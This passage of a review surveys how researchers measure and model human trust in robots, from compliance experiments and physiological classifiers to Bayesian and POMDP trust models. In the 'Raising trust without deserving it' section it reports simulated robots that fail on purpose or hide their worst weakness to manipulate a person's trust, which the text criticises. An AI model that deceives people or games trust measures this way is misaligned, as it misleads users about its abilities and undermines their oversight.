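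But false alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory does not predict. Students with this aid did worse at the joystick task than those with the perfect aid, even in trials where no alert sounded. They seem to have watched the gauge when they did not need to. The rates of agreement with a correct silence were 92% and 93%, so Dixon and colleagues would have missed this effect if they had recorded only the students' answers about the gauge.

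They offer several possible explanations. The false-alarm group heard many more alerts, which may have distracted them. People notice a false alarm more easily than a miss, so they may conclude that the whole machine is unreliable. They may also check the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alert, although their slow responses make this less likely. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, recorded where people looked while they flew a simulated drone. Frequent false alarms also drew their attention to the gauges in that study.

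Trust may matter more for compliance than for reliance. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a dissertation with 88 participants, argues that false alarms reduce compliance by reducing trust, but that trust does not explain the link between misses and reliance. People may watch a machine that misses failures because they know it misses them, regardless of how they feel about it.

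The experiment also shows why a high compliance rate is not always desirable. Students followed about 67% of the alerts from the aid that gave false alarms, as calculated from the agreement rates. Someone who followed only the real alerts would have followed 56%.

### Tasks that researchers design to reveal trust

In ordinary work, people may rarely have to decide whether to trust a robot. Researchers therefore design tasks that force the decision.

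One of the best-known measures comes from economics. In the investment game, which Berg and colleagues published in 1995, a player receives some money and chooses how much to send to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner then decides how much to return. If a player has £10 and sends £6 to a robot, the robot receives £18. The player ends up with £13 if the robot returns half and £4 if it returns nothing. The measure of trust is the share sent, which here is 0.6.

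According to Kohn and colleagues, researchers usually run the game after people have worked with the machine, so that it measures the trust they have built up. The game produces a clear number, and players have something at stake. But a player may send money because they enjoy gambling or want to seem generous. It is also unclear how well a person's willingness to send a robot £6 predicts their willingness to let it carry medicines.

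Other tasks involve an odd request. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) invited 40 people to a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. The participants were supposedly visiting a friend for lunch, but the friend was out and a robot received them. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for others it carried out the wrong instruction and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

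The robot then asked people to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe and, finally, log in to the friend's account with a password it gave them. People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues report in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* that 27 of the 40 people poured the juice. People's willingness did depend on the kind of request, for example on whether they could undo its effects.

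The experiment is weak evidence that people trust robots far too much. People can infer little from a robot's poor steering about whether its owner wants the letters thrown away, and they may have assumed that the friend had left instructions. With 40 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the two groups.

The participants' explanations make the result even harder to interpret. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) reports that 26 people said in some form that they were just following instructions. Eight said that they were taking part in an experiment or wouldn't normally behave this way, and six expressed regret. Some thought of the robot as an extension of the researchers, and a few mentioned Milgram's experiments on obedience. Compliance may therefore measure trust in the university behind the robot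 rather than trust in the robot itself.

*A Matter of Height* (2025) measured compliance with a request that seemed to come after the experiment. Researchers told participants that they had finished. While the participants waited for their credits, a robot came in with a tablet and asked for volunteers to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. Compliance was the number of questions people offered to answer, which gives a finer scale than yes or no. Because the experiment seemed to be over, people were less likely to think that they had to obey for its sake. However, the study concerned the robot's height rather than trust, and someone may agree to answer questions out of kindness or boredom.

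Researchers also ask people to hand over objects or control to a robot. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) showed 46 people videos of unfamiliar robots. In one scene the robot asked for a driving licence or other identification, in another it told people to follow it during a fire alarm, and in a third it asked them to unplug a cable from a cleaning robot. The robots were TIAGo, which has a partly human shape, and a Turtlebot, a small box on wheels.

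More people said they would follow TIAGo in the fire (93%, against 79% for the Turtlebot). But more said they would comply when the Turtlebot asked for identification (38% against 25%) or asked them to unplug the cable (88% against 66%). Participants said that TIAGo looked professional, with shoulders like a policeman's, while the Turtlebot looked cute and harmless. Participants were predicting their own behaviour, and might act differently with a real robot.

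One way to measure trust is to count how often people take control from a robot. In one study that Law and Scheutz describe, a robot cleared objects off a table, and people who moved objects themselves less often were counted as trusting it more.

### Other reasons to leave a robot alone

Suppose an operator watches three hospital delivery robots for an hour and can steer any of them remotely, but only one at a time. She steers robot A for 24 minutes, robot B for 12 and robot C for 3. Her reliance on each robot, measured as the share of the hour she did not steer it, is 60% for A, 80% for B and 95% for C, so she seems to trust C most.

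The log also shows that C got stuck five times. Four of those times, she was busy steering A or B, and C eventually freed itself. The one time she was not busy, she took over. Her takeover rate for C is therefore one in five overall, but one in one when she was not busy. A single case is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that she trusts C. She may have left C alone the other four times because she was too busy to take over.

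The same 95% could have other causes. The remote controls may not work in the basement where C drives, so she has no alternative. She may always deal with A first out of habit. Or her supervisor may have told her to leave C alone because engineers are testing it. In each case she could distrust C and still score highly on reliance.

People have also complied with robots without trusting them much. Washburn and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot asked students to let it into their dormitory. In interviews afterwards, many of those who had let it in said they had recognised it as a security risk. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* reports a study in which a robot directed people through a tedious task. About half continued even after saying they wanted to stop, which looks more like obedience than trust.

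A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. Washburn and colleagues had students in a university library follow a robot and deliver packages where it stopped. Nobody opened an emergency exit when the robot waited in front of it for a minute. The students may have been sensibly cautious, but the robot only made a sound, and some didn't know what they were supposed to do. At an open common room, 9 of the 11 students who were alone left an unlabelled package on the floor outside. When the package had a label, three out of four took it into the room. The label showed them what to do, but it may not have changed their trust in the robot.

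### How experiments separate the causes

Researchers usually address this by changing one possible cause and holding the others steady. A researcher could have the operator with three robots repeat the hour while watching only C. If her reliance on C falls from 95% to 60%, workload probably explains much of the first result. The researcher could also give her controls that work everywhere, change the order of the robots on her screen to disrupt her habits, and make clear that she is free to intervene. The researcher could then vary how often C fails and see whether her reliance changes in response.

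It also helps to know how good people think they are at the job. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic model in which people tend to rely on a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. If two operators trust C equally, the one who is more confident at steering will tend to take over more often. Kohn and colleagues describe a pair of questions from Lee and Moray that measures trust and self-confidence. Lee and Moray also suggested that operators prefer manual control but dislike switching, so a takeover may mean that their doubt has outgrown their reluctance to switch.

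Researchers can vary the risk as well. Law and Scheutz describe an experiment with a simulated self-driving car in which some participants believed they would get a small electric shock if it crashed. These participants took over more often than the others, although the car drove no differently, and said they did so because they didn't trust it. The same doubts might not have shown in their behaviour without the threat of a shock.

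Salem and colleagues point out that an ethics board is unlikely to approve a truly dangerous experiment, and that participants may feel safe in any study a university has approved. People may therefore follow a robot in a laboratory that they would ignore at home.

Researchers can also ask people for their reasons, using a neutral question. Weerawardhana and colleagues asked "Why did you comply?" instead of "Did you trust?", because people who have just followed a robot may readily agree that they trusted it. Participants cited the robot's voice, its movement and the situation, as well as trust. People don't always know their own reasons, but their answers can suggest which causes to test next. Kohn and colleagues recommend combining behavioural measures with questionnaires, as *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* did in 2026.

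### Why relation-based trust has few behavioural measures

Most of these measures suit performance-based trust, because takeovers and delegation both need a task that either a person or a robot could do. Relation-based trust concerns sincerity and social norms, so there may be no task to take over. If a nurse suspects that the delivery robot records conversations, steering it herself won't address her concern. She may change the subject when it comes by, but that is hard to detect from a log.

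Law and Scheutz found only one purely relation-based measure, the amount of private information people would share with a robot. But some people share private information with anyone, so researchers would need to know how much each participant tells a stranger, or compare how much the same person tells two different robots.

Other measures mix the two kinds of trust. In one game, a robot promised not to use a power-up against the player if the player made the same promise, and then broke the promise. The researchers counted how often players retaliated. Players who did not retaliate may have believed the robot would now keep its promise, or may only have expected it to gain nothing by cheating again.

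Law and Scheutz suggest using games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma more, in which two players do well if they cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. None of the 33 studies they reviewed had used one. Such games make a player depend on the robot's good faith without requiring a dangerous robot. They work less well if players think the robot has no use for the winnings, or that a researcher has decided its moves in advance.

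## Measures taken from the body and the eyes

Questionnaires interrupt work, and takeovers and delegation reveal trust only when someone makes a decision. Some researchers therefore record signals that the body produces all the time. A nurse who works with the delivery robot might wear a watch that measures her pulse and how much her skin sweats, and glasses that track where she looks. A computer would then estimate her trust in the robot from these signals. Wacquez and colleagues add that people find it hard to control such signals, so the signals may help when someone hides their feelings.

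### From a signal to a trust score

Sensors record signals such as voltage on the scalp, which researchers must convert into a trust score in several steps. *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines* (Akash, Hu and colleagues, 2018) is an early example. Participants imagined driving a car with a sensor that reported either an obstacle or a clear road. After each report, they chose "trust" or "distrust" and learned whether they had been correct. The car's sensor was always right in one block of trials and right only half the time in another.

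The team recorded skin conductance from two fingers and the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). They used software to remove traces of muscle and eye movements, and discarded the data from two of the nine electrodes because blinking had contaminated it. They also left out three of the 48 participants because their EEG recordings looked abnormal.

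Next, they cut the recordings into one-second pieces, each overlapping the next by half, and kept only those that fell between a report and the participant's response. They described each piece with 149 numerical features. One feature was the average frequency of the brain waves at an electrode, and another was how closely the activity at two electrodes rose and fell together. Only two features came from the skin, and one of these was among the 12 the team selected as most useful across participants.

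A classifier is a program that learns from examples how to sort new cases into categories. Each example needs a label, the answer the program should learn to give. Akash and colleagues labelled every piece from the reliable trials "trust" and every piece from the faulty trials "distrust". The classifier then gave the probability that a person trusted the sensor, and the researchers smoothed this probability over 15 readings to prevent sudden jumps.

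The classifier was right 71% of the time on average when it used the same features for everyone, but its accuracy ranged from 55% for one participant to almost 100% for another. When the team chose features separately for each person, average accuracy rose to 79% with only four or five features each.

The classifier recognised distrust better than trust, so it often mistook trust for distrust. Akash and colleagues argue that this would do little harm, since the machine's goal would be to increase trust. That argument is weak if the goal is calibration, because a machine that tried to increase the trust of someone who already trusted it could cause overtrust.

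### What each signal is supposed to show

**Gaze.** Eye trackers record where people look, how often and for how long. People who trust a machine should need to check it less, and gaze measures this checking in finer detail than logs do. Gaze also has some of the most direct evidence linking it to trust. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023, for NASA) combined three experiments in which automation helped people monitor a system. People with more performance-based trust looked at the monitoring task less often, but the analysis found no such relationship for trust in the automation's process or purpose. This makes sense, because watching a machine can show whether it is working but reveals much less about what its designers intended.

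*Keep Your Scanners Peeled* reports a consistent relationship between gaze and self-reported trust among 35 people who did a visually demanding task in a driving simulator while the car drove itself. In *Automation to Autonomy*, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025) followed 75 people over three sessions with a signalling system that was 70% reliable. Performance-based trust rose over time and people looked at the monitoring task less. This doesn't prove that trust caused the change in gaze, as people may also have become tired or bored.

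Gaze, like other behavioural measures, can change for reasons other than trust. A nurse may stop watching the delivery robot because a patient needs her, or keep watching it because it is new and amusing.

**Skin conductance.** Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, and sweat glands respond to arousal, the body's general level of alertness. If working with a trusted partner is less stressful, conductance should be lower when trust is high. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* describes evidence for this association. But heat and movement also affect conductance. Akash and colleagues kept their laboratory at 22–23°C and asked participants to hold their hands still on the desk, which a nurse pushing a bed can't do.

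**Heart activity.** Researchers record the heart's electrical signal with an electrocardiogram (ECG), or use a watch that detects the pulse with light. They then calculate heart rate and heart rate variability, which is how much the time between beats changes. The reasoning is again that trust reduces stress. Wacquez and colleagues cite experiments in which classifiers reached 68% accuracy with heart measures and 69% with skin conductance. Kohn and colleagues expect both signals to work best in stressful situations, where trust could calm people. They doubt that either signal will ever correlate more than moderately with trust.

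**Brain activity.** EEG responds within a fraction of a second, before a person has acted or answered a question. Researchers usually divide the signal into frequency bands. Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) report in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* that earlier work links theta and alpha waves at the front of the head to mental workload and cognitive control, and the faster beta and gamma waves to confidence in decisions. None of these signals reflects trust alone, so a classifier has to find a pattern across many electrodes and bands, and that pattern may differ between people.

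The relationship between brain activity and trust may also differ between machines. Hopko and Mehta (2021), in *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, point out that most research on it concerns decision aids or cyber technology. A robot arm moving close to someone's face may provoke reactions that a program giving advice on a screen does not.

### Has the model seen these people before?

*Using Physiological Measures, Gaze, and Facial Expressions to Model Human Trust* (Green and Iqbal, 2025) reports much higher accuracy than Akash and colleagues did. In the study, 30 adults supervised a physical robot arm as it assembled four toy sandwiches. Participants had to report the robot's mistakes while solving word searches, and believed that a $5 bonus depended on how well they did both. For half of them, the robot put an ingredient of the third and fourth sandwiches in the storage bin by mistake.

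A watch recorded pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature, glasses recorded gaze, and a camera filmed facial expressions. After each sandwich, which took about four minutes, participants rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 5. Green and Iqbal divided the recordings into 30-second windows that started every 10 seconds, and labelled each window with the participant's rating for that sandwich. They then trained six kinds of classifier. The table shows the accuracy of two of them, extra trees, which combines many decision trees and can learn complicated patterns, and logistic regression, which is simpler.

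| Signals | Extra trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 52.6% | 55.1% |
| Facial expressions | 57.5% | 55.2% |
| Skin temperature | 64.1% | 52.6% |
| Skin conductance | 67.9% | 62.1% |
| Gaze | 72.8% | 57.1% |
| Skin conductance and temperature | 92.5% | 62.5% |
| All except facial expressions | 97.5% | 57.2% |
| All five | 75.0% | 57.5% |

The 97.5% figure comes from tenfold cross-validation. The researchers split the data into ten parts and test the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. Green and Iqbal report no test on people left out of the training data.

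This matters because neighbouring windows share 20 of their 30 seconds, and the thousands of windows have at most 120 ratings among them. If the researchers assigned windows to the ten parts at random, almost every test window had a near copy with the same rating in the training data. Skin temperature and conductance also tend to change slowly, so together they may identify a particular person and sandwich. A classifier could then reproduce the rating for that sandwich without learning anything about trust. The results fit this explanation, because accuracy rises sharply when the two slow signals are combined, but only for classifiers flexible enough to memorise such details.

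The ratings are another reason for doubt. Participants who lost trust when the robot made its first mistake gave a lower rating at the end of that sandwich, and Green and Iqbal applied this rating to the whole four minutes. A classifier that labels nearly every window correctly must therefore also report a loss of trust in windows from before the mistake.

*Trust Recognition in Human-Robot Cooperation Using EEG* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a classifier's measured accuracy can depend on how the data are split for testing. Sixteen students each played 30 one-minute trials of a cooking game with simulated robots of three levels of ability. After each trial they answered three questions, and the researchers used the answers to label the whole trial "trust" or "distrust". The researchers then trained a classifier to predict these labels from one-second slices of the EEG recordings.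 Its accuracy was 75% when slices from the same trial could appear in both the training and the test data, but fell to 62% when the researchers kept whole trials out of the training data. They had balanced the labels so that guessing would be right about half the time. The classifier therefore lost roughly half of its advantage over guessing.

Holding out all of a participant's data is usually an even harder test, and Akash and colleagues only partly did this. They chose their 12 features using data from 33 participants, then tested those features on the other 12 participants and got 73% accuracy. This suggests that the same features are useful for different people. But they trained a new classifier for each of these 12 participants on that person's own data, so the result doesn't show that a finished classifier would work on someone new.

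Their design also confounds trust with time. Each participant had the reliable sensor in one block and the faulty one in the other, so a classifier trained on one person could partly be detecting tiredness or a drying electrode. Half the participants had the blocks in the opposite order, but that can't solve the problem when each person has their own classifier.

A hospital that bought such a system would want it to work for a nurse on her first day. A system that first needed an hour of labelled recordings from each nurse might still be useful, but the hospital would have to collect trust ratings from each of them and perhaps repeat this when the robot changed.

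The studies also disagree about which signals predict trust best. In *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), facial features consistently predicted trust better than skin conductance. Green and Iqbal found the opposite, and adding facial expressions to their best combination reduced its accuracy from 97.5% to 75%. Their participants often looked down at the word searches, which hid their faces from the camera, so the best sensor may depend on where people have to look while they work.

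### Arousal, stress and workload

The nurse's pulse and skin conductance may rise as the delivery robot approaches because she distrusts it, or because she has just climbed the stairs, is late with a patient's medicine or has argued with a colleague. The signals could also be low because she has decided never to use the robot and no longer cares what it does.

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) left physiological measures out of a US Army study of aviators because they consider arousal closer to stress than to trust. An earlier review by their laboratory had found several such measures suitable for aviation medicine, but all of them tracked arousal.

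An experiment with a physical robot shows how hard it can be to separate trust from workload. In *PPTP*, Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025) had 30 people take turns with a robot arm to stack ten blocks. On their own turns, participants steered the arm with a keyboard. In the easy task they could see the blocks directly, in the medium task they saw them only through cameras, and in the hard task the camera images were inverted. Participants rated their trust after each block, while sensors recorded heart activity, skin conductance and muscle activity.

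The classifier sorted trust into low, medium and high with 78.5% accuracy from the body signals alone. Accuracy rose to 81.1% when it also used a score for how straight the blocks were stacked. Other real-time trust models mostly rely on records of success or failure, which are less detailed than this score.

Trust and mental workload were both lowest in the easy task and highest in the hard one. People who struggled with inverted images may have come to appreciate a robot that didn't. A classifier that detected only how hard people were working would also have predicted their trust fairly well. The same classifier might report high trust for a nurse who was overloaded because the robot kept failing.

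Researchers could check whether a trust estimate is measuring workload by varying workload and the robot's reliability separately. They could make the person's task harder while keeping the robot equally reliable, then make the robot fail more often while keeping the task the same. If the estimate changed in the first case but people's own ratings of trust did not, it would be measuring workload. Trust and workload may be difficult to separate with a single sensor. Akash and colleagues cite a study of text chat in which both trust and mental load affected skin conductance.

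### What the classifier learns from its labels

Most of these classifiers are trained on questionnaire answers, so they reproduce the questionnaires' faults. If nurses rate the robot highly out of politeness, a perfect classifier will predict those high ratings, whether or not the nurses trust the robot. High accuracy therefore shows only that a classifier can predict questionnaire answers.

Turning ratings into categories can add further errors. Xu and colleagues set a different boundary between "trust" and "distrust" for each student so that both categories would be about equally common. For a student who liked all the robots, "distrust" could mean slightly less trust than usual.

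Akash and colleagues avoided questionnaires by using the sensor's reliability as the label, so a participant who remained suspicious of the reliable sensor still counted as trusting it. Their labels describe the sensor's trustworthiness, which they assumed people's trust would follow. An online test with 581 people gave this assumption some support, since average trust was high in reliable trials and low in faulty ones. But averages don't show what a particular person felt at a particular moment.

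Supporters of physiological measures reply that continuous signals can show changes that a single questionnaire after the task misses. If the delivery robot blocks a nurse's way for ten seconds and then works well for the rest of the shift, her gaze and pulse could show when the incident happened and how long it affected her. A watch can record her pulse for hours without interrupting her, but EEG caps are far less convenient.

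Qin and colleagues asked for ratings much more often to try to follow these changes more closely. Their participants worked with four simulated satellite systems on four separate days and moved a slider every 30 seconds to show how much they trusted the system. Everyone first received the same definition of trust, based on Lee and See's. A model that tracked how trust develops over time matched the slider ratings better than one that treated each moment separately, which supports the idea that the order of events matters.

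Even so, the slider can only confirm the model's estimates every 30 seconds. If the EEG estimate drops and recovers between two ratings, neither rating can show whether trust changed or the person was briefly distracted. Continuous signals may therefore be most useful for deciding when to ask people about their trust. If a nurse's pulse and gaze change suddenly as the robot passes, her phone could show her a single question about it once she is free, while she still remembers what happened.

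## Models that estimate trust while the robot works

A robot could make better decisions if it estimated how much its user trusts it. If a nurse has stopped checking whether urgent samples arrive, the delivery robot could remind her to check. If she has lost confidence in it since a breakdown, it could explain what went wrong. *When To Seek Help* (2024) argues more generally that people's trust influences what they plan to do, so a robot needs a model of that trust to predict their actions.

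A nurse who works with a delivery robot can't fill in a questionnaire after every trip it makes, and she may not want to wear sensors. Researchers have therefore developed models that estimate trust from events the robot can log, such as whether it succeeded and whether she took over. Each model has a rule for how trust changes after an event. Researchers still use questionnaire ratings to set the rule's parameters and to check the model's estimates.

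### Lee and Moray's time-series model

Lee and Moray published one of the earliest of these models in 1992. As Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe it, present trust depends on trust at the previous moment, on how well the task is going and on whether the automation has failed. In simplified form:

trust now = a × previous trust + b × performance − c × fault

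The fault term is 1 if something has gone wrong and 0 otherwise. Researchers estimate a, b and c from people's ratings.

Suppose a is 0.8, b is 0.2 and c is 0.3 for one nurse (all invented values). The delivery robot's performance is steady at 0.9, and her trust has settled at 0.9 too. One fault reduces her trust to 0.60. If the robot then works normally, her trust rises to 0.66, 0.71 and 0.75 over the next three deliveries. The fault's effect fades gradually because each new value of trust includes 80% of the previous one.

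*Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) describes the model as suitable for deciding in real time whether a person or a robot should be in control. But the model's rule is linear, so a fault has the same immediate effect on a nurse's first day with the robot as after a year. The rule can also give impossible values. With the numbers above, five faults in a row would reduce trust to −0.11, which a programmer would have to replace with 0.

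### OPTIMo

Lee and Moray's model uses what the machine did but not how the person responded. In 2015 Xu and Dudek published the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), which uses both. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that uses probabilities to describe how several quantities affect one another from one moment to the next. Trust is the hidden state, which the robot cannot observe directly, so the robot stores a probability for each possible level of trust.

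*Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) lists OPTIMo's four inputs:

| Input | Values |
|---|---|
| The robot's performance | 0 or 1 |
| Whether the person intervened | 0 or 1 |
| Whether the person's trust fell, stayed the same or rose | −1, 0 or +1 |
| The person's own trust rating | Anything from 0 to 1 |

Performance is a cause of trust, while the other three inputs are evidence of it. At each step the model first predicts trust from its previous level and the robot's performance. It then corrects the prediction using Bayes' rule:

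new probability of a trust level ∝ predicted probability of that level × probability of the person's response at that level

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the model rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In an invented example with only two trust levels, a model predicts a 60% chance that an operator's trust is high and a 40% chance that it is low. She takes over from the robot 10% of the time when her trust is high and 50% of the time when it is low. If she takes over now, the model corrects the chance that her trust is high to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.20), or 23%. If she leaves the robot alone, the model raises it to 73%.

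With this correction, as with any measure based on takeovers, an operator who is too busy to take over can be scored as trusting the robot. Xu and Dudek train a separate copy of the model for each user. This helps with stable habits, such as a general reluctance to take over, but not with hour-to-hour changes in workload if the model has no record of them.

Xu and Dudek tested OPTIMo with data from a large group of roboticists who supervised a simulated patrol. OPTIMo predicted their trust more accurately than several earlier models and responded faster to changes. However, roboticists know why robots fail, so their trust may change differently from that of other users, such as nurses.

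### The Beta model

Guo and Yang's model needs only the robot's record of successes and failures, plus some trust ratings to adjust it to the user. It represents trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. These work like running totals of good and bad experiences:

estimated trust = α ÷ (α + β)

After a success, the model adds a fixed weight to α. After a failure, it adds another fixed weight to β.

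Suppose a nurse's trust starts at Beta(2, 2), which gives an estimate of 2/4, or 0.50. A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 3 to β. After eight successes, α is 10 and the estimate is 10/12, or 0.83. One failure then raises β from 2 to 5, and the estimate falls to 10/15, or 0.67. If failures counted the same as successes, the estimate would be 10/13, or 0.77.

The heavier weight reflects the finding that a bad experience usually changes trust more than a good one. For this nurse, one failure counts as much as three successes. The weight describes her reaction, not the reliability of the robot, which succeeded in eight of nine deliveries (89%).

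If the robot's success rate r stays constant, estimated trust eventually settles at:

r × success weight ÷ (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

With weights of 1 and 3, trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75. This doesn't necessarily mean the nurse undertrusts the robot, because losing a sample may do more harm than delivering one does good, and a trust of 0.75 is not a prediction of a 75% success rate.

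Trust also becomes more stable as the totals grow. A failure on the nurse's first delivery would reduce her trust from 0.50 to 0.29. After 90 successes and 10 failures, another failure would reduce it only from 0.74 to 0.72. But the estimate depends only on the totals, so the order of events doesn't affect the final estimate. A nurse whose robot failed a month ago and one whose robot failed this morning get the same score if their totals match. In Lee and Moray's model, the recent failure would count for more.

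Guo and Yang tested the model on an existing dataset of 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' threat detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, Guo and Yang learned which starting values and weights were common among the other 38, then adjusted them using that person's ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that.

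| Model | Average error, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Beta model | 0.072 |
| Lee and Moray's model | 0.101 |
| OPTIMo, adapted | 0.139 |

The comparison is unfair to OPTIMo, because Guo and Yang removed its information about when people intervened so that all three models would use the same robot data. They also didn't report the accuracy of simply repeating each person's last rating, which could be quite high because most people's trust settled after the early trials.

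The model still relies on people rating their trust. Its average error rose from 0.059 with a rating every second trial to 0.085 with one every 25 trials. It also fitted some people badly. Four participants, whom Guo and Yang call "disbelievers", almost always reported very low trust whatever the drones did. The trust of others, called "oscillators", swung up and down too much for the model to follow.

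The model assumes that the robot's ability never changes, that every task either succeeds or fails, and that the user learns the result immediately. Real failures are often less clear. Guo and Yang give the example of a home robot that reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment that the doctor has moved. The person discovers the mistake only on arriving. If the robot logged the reminder as a success, its trust estimate would be wrong from then on.

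Later work extends the model. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) updates trust throughout a task instead of only at the end. *TIP* (2023) also accounts for what people hear from each other. If a nurse learns how much a colleague trusts the robot, the model compares this with her own trust and updates her totals. TIP assumes that colleagues report their trust truthfully and as a single number.

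A single trust score may not be enough to predict what someone will do. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2020) asked people online whether they would hand control to a simulated drone. People's overall trust was strongly related to what they thought of the drone's capability and intentions, but it didn't determine whether they would delegate a particular task.

### Planning around a person's trust

A robot can also use its estimate to choose what to do next. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people and a robot arm clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team scored points as follows:

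| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues modeled this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard method for planning when part of the situation is hidden. The robot can observe which objects are left but not how much the person trusts it, so it stores a probability for each of seven trust levels. It updates these probabilities after every move and chooses the action with the highest expected total score, including points it could win later if trust changes.

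To do this, it needs one rule for how trust changes and another for how trust affects behaviour. Chen and colleagues estimated both from 222 people who did the task online. In the first rule, the next level of trust is a linear function of the current one, with different numbers for each outcome. In the second, trust determines p, the person's belief about how likely the robot is to succeed with the object:

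chance of letting the robot continue = S(p × points for success + (1 − p) × points for failure)

The function S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The model predicts that someone who gives the robot an even chance (p = 0.5) would let it take a bottle 62% of the time but the wine glass only 5% of the time. At p = 0.9, the figures are 71% for a bottle and 86% for the glass. Building trust first therefore helps the robot much more with the glass than with a bottle.

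The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and the glass last. A comparison robot that ignored changes in trust started with the glass because it was worth the most. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored higher, both among 201 people who watched videos online and among 20 who worked with a real robot arm. With the real arm, nobody stopped the trust-aware robot from taking the can, and people stopped it from taking the glass 71% less often than they stopped the comparison robot.

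This is good evidence that a robot should start with low-risk jobs, but weaker evidence that it needs a running estimate of trust, because a fixed rule of "bottles first, glass last" might have worked just as well. Neither robot dropped anything, so stepping in was always a mistake. The model that included trust also predicted people's choices only slightly better than one without it, even though it had more adjustable parameters.

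### Raising trust without deserving it

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would fail with the wine glass 90% of the time. They also let it fail on purpose and made the bottles worth less. When its goal was the team's score, the robot reached for the fish can first to test the person's trust. If the person let it continue, their trust was probably too high, so the robot deliberately failed with the bottles. The person was then more likely to step in when the robot reached for the glass.

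By contrast, a robot whose goal was to maximise trust reached for the glass first, when trust was lowest and the person was most likely to step in, so that the person would not see it fail. Its average score over 10,000 simulated runs was −1.65, compared with −1.36 for the robot that aimed for a high score.

The trust-maximising robot therefore gained trust partly by hiding its worst weakness, without getting better at lifting glasses. Similarly, if a manufacturer programmed a hospital robot to raise nurses' trust scores, the robot might make easy linen deliveries while the nurses were watching and leave the difficult routes for the night. Their trust would rise even though the robot lost as many samples as before. A running estimate of trust could make the problem worse, because the robot could use it to learn what impresses each nurse.

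Some researchers aim to increase trust, as the title of Xu's *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016) indicates. Increasing trust is reasonable when people trust a good robot too little, but the robot must then accurately estimate both its own ability and their trust. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), a survey of trust models, argues that trust should be calibrated rather than maximised.

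Calibrating trust can involve deception. The simulated robot that failed on purpose brought trust closer to its real ability with the glass, but misled the person about its ability with bottles. Chen and colleagues used deliberate failure partly because their arm could not speak. A robot with a voice or a screen could warn people that it often drops glasses.

### What researchers have built and how they test it

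*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers, selected from 1,916 published from 2013 to 2023, in which researchers built trust models for robots or similar agents and tested them in experiments. Some of these models estimate a person's trust in the robot, and others score how much the robot should trust someone else.

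More than half of the papers (54) use only deterministic models, in which the same inputs always give the same trust value. Most deterministic models add up several factors with fixed weights, much as Lee and Moray's does. Another 28 papers use probabilistic models, including OPTIMo, the Beta model and Chen and colleagues' planner. Eight use machine learning, two use game theory and nine combine methods.

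The robots vary widely, and many papers don't specify a robot. The table counts papers by the robot's role, and some papers appear more than once.

| Type of robot | Others trust the robot | The robot trusts others |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified or other | 28 | 20 |
| Mobile robot | 13 | 6 |
| Drone | 12 | 3 |
| Robot arm | 12 | 14 |
| Self-driving vehicle | 7 | 0 |
| Humanoid | 4 | 5 |

Researchers tested 55 of the 101 models only in computer simulations and 30 only in the physical world, mostly in laboratories. They tested eight more with people who watched videos or used simulations, and the remaining eight in a mix of these settings. The simulation group includes OPTIMo, which Xu and Dudek tested with data from real people. In other simulations, researchers chose the inputs themselves and checked whether the model's output looked sensible. This can show that the equations work as intended,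 but not that they describe how people's trust actually changes.

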